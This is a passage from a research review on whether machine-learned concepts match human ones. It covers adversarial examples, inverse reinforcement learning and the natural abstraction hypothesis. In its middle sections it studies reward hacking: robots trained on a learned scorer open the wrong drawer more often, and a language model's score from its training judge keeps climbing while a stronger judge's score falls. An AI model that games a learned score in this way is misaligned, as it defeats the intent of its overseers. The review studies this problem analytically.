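Ordinary networks misplace boundaries as well. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eight ImageNet classifiers, not chosen for robustness, on 300 generated pictures that range from duck to rabbit. The classifiers switched from "duck" to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people did, and most switched more abruptly. The difference was similar across networks of very different designs, so the researchers suspect that training data and objectives matter more than design.

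Adversarial training encourages a network to place boundaries correctly near its training photographs, but gives it no information about hybrids far from any photograph. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what each class looks like instead of only how to tell it from the others. Such classifiers predicted human answers better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they have not yet been tested on this question at ImageNet scale.

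### Training on human judgements of similarity

A more direct way to make a network's concepts human-like is to train it on people's judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Ordinary networks do reasonably well when the pictures are closely related but organise broad categories poorly. For example, one standard network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures.

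Human judgements are expensive, so the team first adjusted a large network to imitate an existing set of them. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices, close to the maximum of 66.7% that disagreement between people allows. The team then used the teacher to label many ImageNet triplets and trained other networks on these labels. On new triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks chose the human answer 36–57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After training, all of them reached 66–69%. They could exceed the 62% agreement between individual people because the correct answer was the majority's choice. The networks also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer to judge.

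The training improved some kinds of robustness. It raised accuracy when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a class than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary networks tend to get wrong. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but the photographs are unaltered, so doing better on them doesn't show that a network resists an attacker who can compute its gradient. The main experiments include no such attacks.

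Evidence from related networks suggests that training a network on human judgements would not make it resist small perturbations. LPIPS and DreamSim are similarity measures trained on such judgements, and Croce and colleagues report that small perturbations still break both. We should expect this, because people judged ordinary pictures, and a network can reproduce their judgements using features that are faint and easily reversed. Training does not penalise the use of those features unless it also includes attacked pictures.

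Robust training and training on human judgements work well together. When Croce and colleagues trained a robust CLIP network on human judgements, it predicted people's choices about as well as DreamSim and was much harder to attack. None of the 21 networks in the study of controversial stimuli was trained both ways, so we don't know whether the combination also brings category boundaries closer to human ones.

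### Which kinds of match improve

Robust training clearly helps with agreement on nearby images, which is what it optimises. It has some cost in agreement on ordinary images.

Robust training also makes the features a network uses more like the ones people use. The best evidence is that people's similarity judgements fit robust CLIP networks better than ordinary ones, and that people recognise more of the metamers generated from robust networks. However, the improvement is limited to one kind of mismatch. Training with a small perturbation budget stops a network from relying on features that people can't see, but the network can still rely on visible features unrelated to the concept, such as backgrounds.

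Robust training is at best a partial way to make a network agree with people on all images. It seems to move some of the network's boundaries closer to human ones, even far from the training photographs. But robust networks still disagree with people, and with one another, about images that most people find easy to classify. Training with a larger perturbation budget would not solve this, because it would eventually include changes that alter what people see. The network needs information about where people place the boundaries between categories, and robust accuracy doesn't measure whether it has any.

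## What follows for AI systems that act on learned concepts?

A classifier that only sorts photographs does harm when it happens to be given a picture it misclassifies. A system that acts on its concepts can do more harm with the same errors. It may misjudge what people want because it is wrong about how they see a situation, or it may steer towards inputs on which its concepts fail.

### Inferring the wrong values

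In 2023, before proposing concept alignment as a general goal, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues studied machines that learn what people want by watching them (*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*). Their opening example is a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

The formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning. An observer sees a person's path ζ, a series of situations and actions, and works backwards to the reward function R, which describes how much the person values each outcome. The standard method assumes that the person plans with T, a correct account of how actions change the world. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified account T̃, which they call a construal, and infer both unknowns together:

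$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

The test case is a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the blocks in the way have notches that a person can walk through but might not notice. Suppose Alice prefers pink and has not noticed the notches. In one maze she can reach pink anyway. In the other two she thinks she can't, so she walks to yellow.

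The inference can go wrong when an observer misjudges what Alice noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose their preferred goal 90% of the time when they think both are within reach. An observer who assumes that Alice sees the notches gives her three walks a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers yellow, and so ends up 90% sure of yellow. An observer who knows that she missed the notches learns nothing from the two walks to yellow, and is 90% sure of pink because of the remaining walk. An observer who starts out undecided about what she noticed ends up 83% sure of pink.

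In the simulations, too, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong goal in this case, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people watched the same walks, 70% of them inferred the right preference in the hard case and 98–99% did in the three easier ones. Their answers correlated with the joint method's at 0.97 and with the standard method's at 0.76, though each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted. The researchers similarly gave the joint method the list of possible construals, and they acknowledge that a real situation has far too many features for such a list.

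Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

Here γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and the last factor is the largest disagreement about what any action a does in any situation s. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, one overlooked notch gives a limit of 180, although no two strategies can differ by more than 20. The formula therefore guarantees that slight misunderstandings do little harm, but it doesn't show that large ones do much harm, for which the mazes are better evidence.

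Robust perception would not solve this problem. The standard method knows exactly where the notches are, and its mistake is about what Alice knows.

### Meeting errors and searching for them

The experiments on images are more relevant to systems that use a learned concept as a target. Suppose a system's concept of an acceptable plan is wrong for one input in a million. If it judges 1,000 random inputs, it has about a 0.1% chance of making an error. But if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of them lie within 0.086 radii of an error, however the errors are arranged. A search guided by the system's own scores can cover that distance.

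Real inputs are probably not spread out like that, but selecting for high scores can make errors more likely regardless of the geometry. Suppose a system draws k candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If each draw has probability p of being an error, and errors outscore all correct candidates, the system picks an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. When p is one in a million, this probability is about 0.1% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with a million.

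When a system optimises a learned score, the danger comes from errors that optimisation favours, while errors on low-scoring candidates do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring candidate is always the best one.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in robots. They trained a robot's control program to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. For comparison, they trained the same program using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Before this training, the program opened the right drawer in 17.2% of simulated trials and failed by opening a wrong one in 14.1%.

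| Reward used in training | Right drawer, change in simulation | Wrong drawer, change in simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

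Robometer scored a success higher than an opening of the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. It had looked reliable because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

The explanation is a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original behaviour. In the best program, the probability of each behaviour is its original probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that successes (17% of trials) score 0.6, wrong drawers (14%) score 0.5 and all other failures (69%) score 0.1.

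| Penalty β | Successes | Wrong drawers | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |

In this example the scores rank the three outcomes correctly, but moderate training still makes the wrong-drawer error more common because that error scores higher than the failures it replaces. Scores that agree with people about which outcome is best are therefore not enough to prevent an error from becoming more common.

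Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. They also found a repair, shown in the last row of the first table. They rescored each recording after digitally returning the objects that the instruction doesn't mention to their starting places, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This removed the problem without making Robometer's concepts match human ones in general.

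Language models show a similar effect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one to answer medical questions, using a weaker model to judge whether each answer met a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded its answers on a separate test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make the scores move in opposite directions. Leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% with all of them.

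Image generators can degrade in the same way. *NormGuard* (2026) describes how training them on learned scores of human preference can produce over-sharpened pictures with unnatural lighting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such cases as a gap between the scorer's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on the optimised system's outputs. Developers can try to close the gap by collecting new human judgements of the system's latest outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline but helps less with each round. Adversarial training is similar, since it also repeatedly finds the current network's errors and trains on them.

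### Are values harder than pictures?

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In both cases, developers use a limited number of examples to teach a machine a human judgement that nobody can write down as a rule, and the machine has to apply it across an exponentially large space of inputs. Vision models agree with people on nearly every ordinary picture but fail on others that are very close to those pictures, and more than a decade of work has not fixed this. The researchers conclude that good behaviour over all possible images and texts may be even harder.

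There is good reason to expect values to be harder to learn than visual concepts. People mostly agree on which pictures show a cat, anyone can label them, and researchers can measure how much a picture has changed. People disagree far more about values, and often can't judge a plan without knowing its consequences. The analogy also holds for testing. A system can pass any practical number of random tests and still have errors that a search would find, as happened with the network trained on concentric spheres.

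The analogy is weaker as a forecast. The image problem remains unsolved, but the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% in six years. Salvatore and colleagues' geometric explanation for why the problem persists relies on measurements of dimension that partly reflect the noise the measurements started from. Also, a classifier in a robustness test must label whatever an attacker submits, whereas designers can let a system that acts refuse, ask a person, or choose only from plans that people have checked. These options reduce the number of inputs on which the system's values have to be right, but make it somewhat less useful.

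### Does the world supply the concepts?

A more hopeful view is that a machine doesn't have to learn human concepts from human labels alone, because the structure of the world favours some concepts over others. John Wentworth called this the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. The hypothesis has three parts: most physical systems have short summaries that contain all the information relevant to distant parts of the world, human concepts are such summaries, and many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. If it is true, a capable system would already have concepts close to the human ones for trees, cars and people, the things human values are about.

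Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the third part. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Once we know the value of either agent's variable, X<sub>1</sub> carries no further information about X<sub>2</sub>. Alice's variable is a natural latent if we can also work it out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas is an example, because we can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in distant portions are independent.

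The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, both observations contain its value, and all information they share passes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, if hers is a function of Bob's whatever his is, it must be computable from X<sub>1</sub> and from X<sub>2</sub> separately, because Bob could use either one as his variable.

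The conditions are demanding, and a natural latent does not always exist. The guarantee is less satisfying for a looser, probabilistic kind. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever the looser kind does, but an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

The theorem also tolerates the kind of error that matters under optimisation, because it measures mismatch as an average over the inputs the agents expect. If a yes-or-no concept of Alice's differs from the best translation of Bob's in one case in a million, the mismatch is at most about 0.00002 bits. That is negligible by this measure, but a search could still find the exceptions.

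In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that the idea suits "trees" better than "justice", which may depend on accidents of human evolution. Another pointed out that cultures and academic fields divide up the same world differently. Wentworth replied that minds can use different natural concepts, but that these form a discrete set, so two people won't have slightly different notions of snow. Image classifiers look like a counterexample, because their concept of "panda" matches the human one on nearly every photograph but differs from it after a tiny change to the image. A defender could answer that training a network only to produce labels doesn't require it to learn the summary that predicts the rest of the world.

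Recent evidence on whether learners converge is mixed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites a study by Du and colleagues that collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from people and two AI models. The dimensions that explained the models' choices were easy to interpret and aligned closely with the human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models group 1,049 items into categories much as people do, but that most models' typicality scores for those items correlate with people's at less than 0.2. This is worrying for optimisation, because a search for the best example of a concept depends on how the model ranks members of the category as well as on the category's boundary.

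The Platonic representation hypothesis, from 2024, holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the reported convergence in overall structure came from how researchers compared networks of different widths and depths. After correction, models still agreed on which items are close neighbours but, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes, not on how far apart those neighbours are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction itself may remove real convergence, so whether overall structure converges remains open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a higher similarity score than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). Uncorrected scores are therefore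 poor evidence that learning brings models together.

Even if different models really did converge on the same concepts, that would not show that they had learned human ones. Attacks on one image classifier often fool another because both have learned the same faint patterns, which people don't use. Models trained on similar data can share those patterns as easily as they share the concept of a tree.

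### From pictures to text

The theorems about nearby errors need a measure of distance and a probability distribution, and text has no agreed version of either. Mahloujifar and colleagues' result for strings covers discrete inputs, but it assumes independent entries, and the words in a text are far from independent. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a good paraphrase can preserve it while replacing nearly every word. A measure based on human judgement might not help, because the theorems assume that distances obey certain rules, such as being the same in both directions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human judgements of similarity break these rules.

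Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that the mismatch they describe in vision extends to language, where, for any given word, many gibberish sequences probably lead a model to predict it next with high probability. Even if this is true, the number of such sequences would prove as little as it does for pictures, because a tiny share of an enormous space still contains an enormous number of sequences.

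For text, a useful test of robustness is whether a model's judgement stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 recordings of robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. They showed a model the same recording with different wordings and counted how often it called the behaviour a failure under one and a success under another. In one case, the instruction was to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl, and the model reversed its score when the instruction was reworded to begin with "After picking radish".

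| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-4B, trained to score robots | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

These contradictions are real errors, because the rewordings almost never changed the task. Human checkers objected to only one of a sample of 169 rewordings that had passed the team's filter. Larger models in the same family were not more consistent. When 11 models each picked the best of 20 recordings, the less consistent ones made worse picks, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of that correlation may reflect general skill, since the models that specialise in robots were also the most accurate.

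Jeung and colleagues trained a small model on recordings with correct scores and penalised it for scoring rewordings differently. This cut its contradictions on the hardest rewordings from 20.0% to 5.7%, though the correct scores probably account for part of that gain. *reWordBench* (2025) found similar fragility in models that score text, some of which did worse than chance after small changes that should not have mattered. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores also made them more stable under other kinds of change.

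Language models' moral judgements can be more sensitive to how a story is told than to small edits. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum and asked who was at fault. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict in 4–13% of cases when simply asked again. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%. A changed verdict is a mismatch with people only if people would judge both versions alike, which is less certain for a personal conflict than for a slightly altered photograph of a panda. Still, a test limited to small edits would have missed most of the instability. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns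 that a model can pass paraphrasing tests while its moral stance still depends on whether the question is worded positively or negatively.

The geometric proofs don't apply to language models, but these models have the same practical problem. Their learned judgements of text can be right on average and still change for reasons people would consider irrelevant.

### Where agreement has to hold

How closely a learned concept has to match a human one depends on what decides the inputs.

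| Use of the concept | Where it has to match people |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs that nobody has tampered with | On typical inputs, and rare errors cost little unless a single one is catastrophic |
| Screening inputs from an adversary | On every input the adversary can submit |
| Choosing the best of k candidates | On the candidates, where errors much rarer than 1 in k seldom appear |
| Rewarding a system during training | On everything the system produces at each stage, including failures |
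| Open-ended search for the highest score | Wherever the search can go, and above all where scores are highest |

A learned concept needs to agree with the human one nearly everywhere only when the system faces an adversary or runs an open-ended search, and even then only on the inputs that the adversary or search can reach. The pessimistic argument from images is strongest for these two uses. The form of the natural abstraction hypothesis that Wentworth and Lorell have proved supports agreement on the inputs that both the human and the machine expect, so it helps most with the first use in the table.

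Training falls in between, because the system's behaviour changes as it learns and the scorer must still judge the new behaviour correctly. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that developers can often manage this without a perfect concept. Their check needs only recordings of the untrained system and a way to identify the errors that matter, and it correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they applied it. The check can't detect a kind of error that never appears in those recordings, so a system that discovers new behaviour needs further checks during training.
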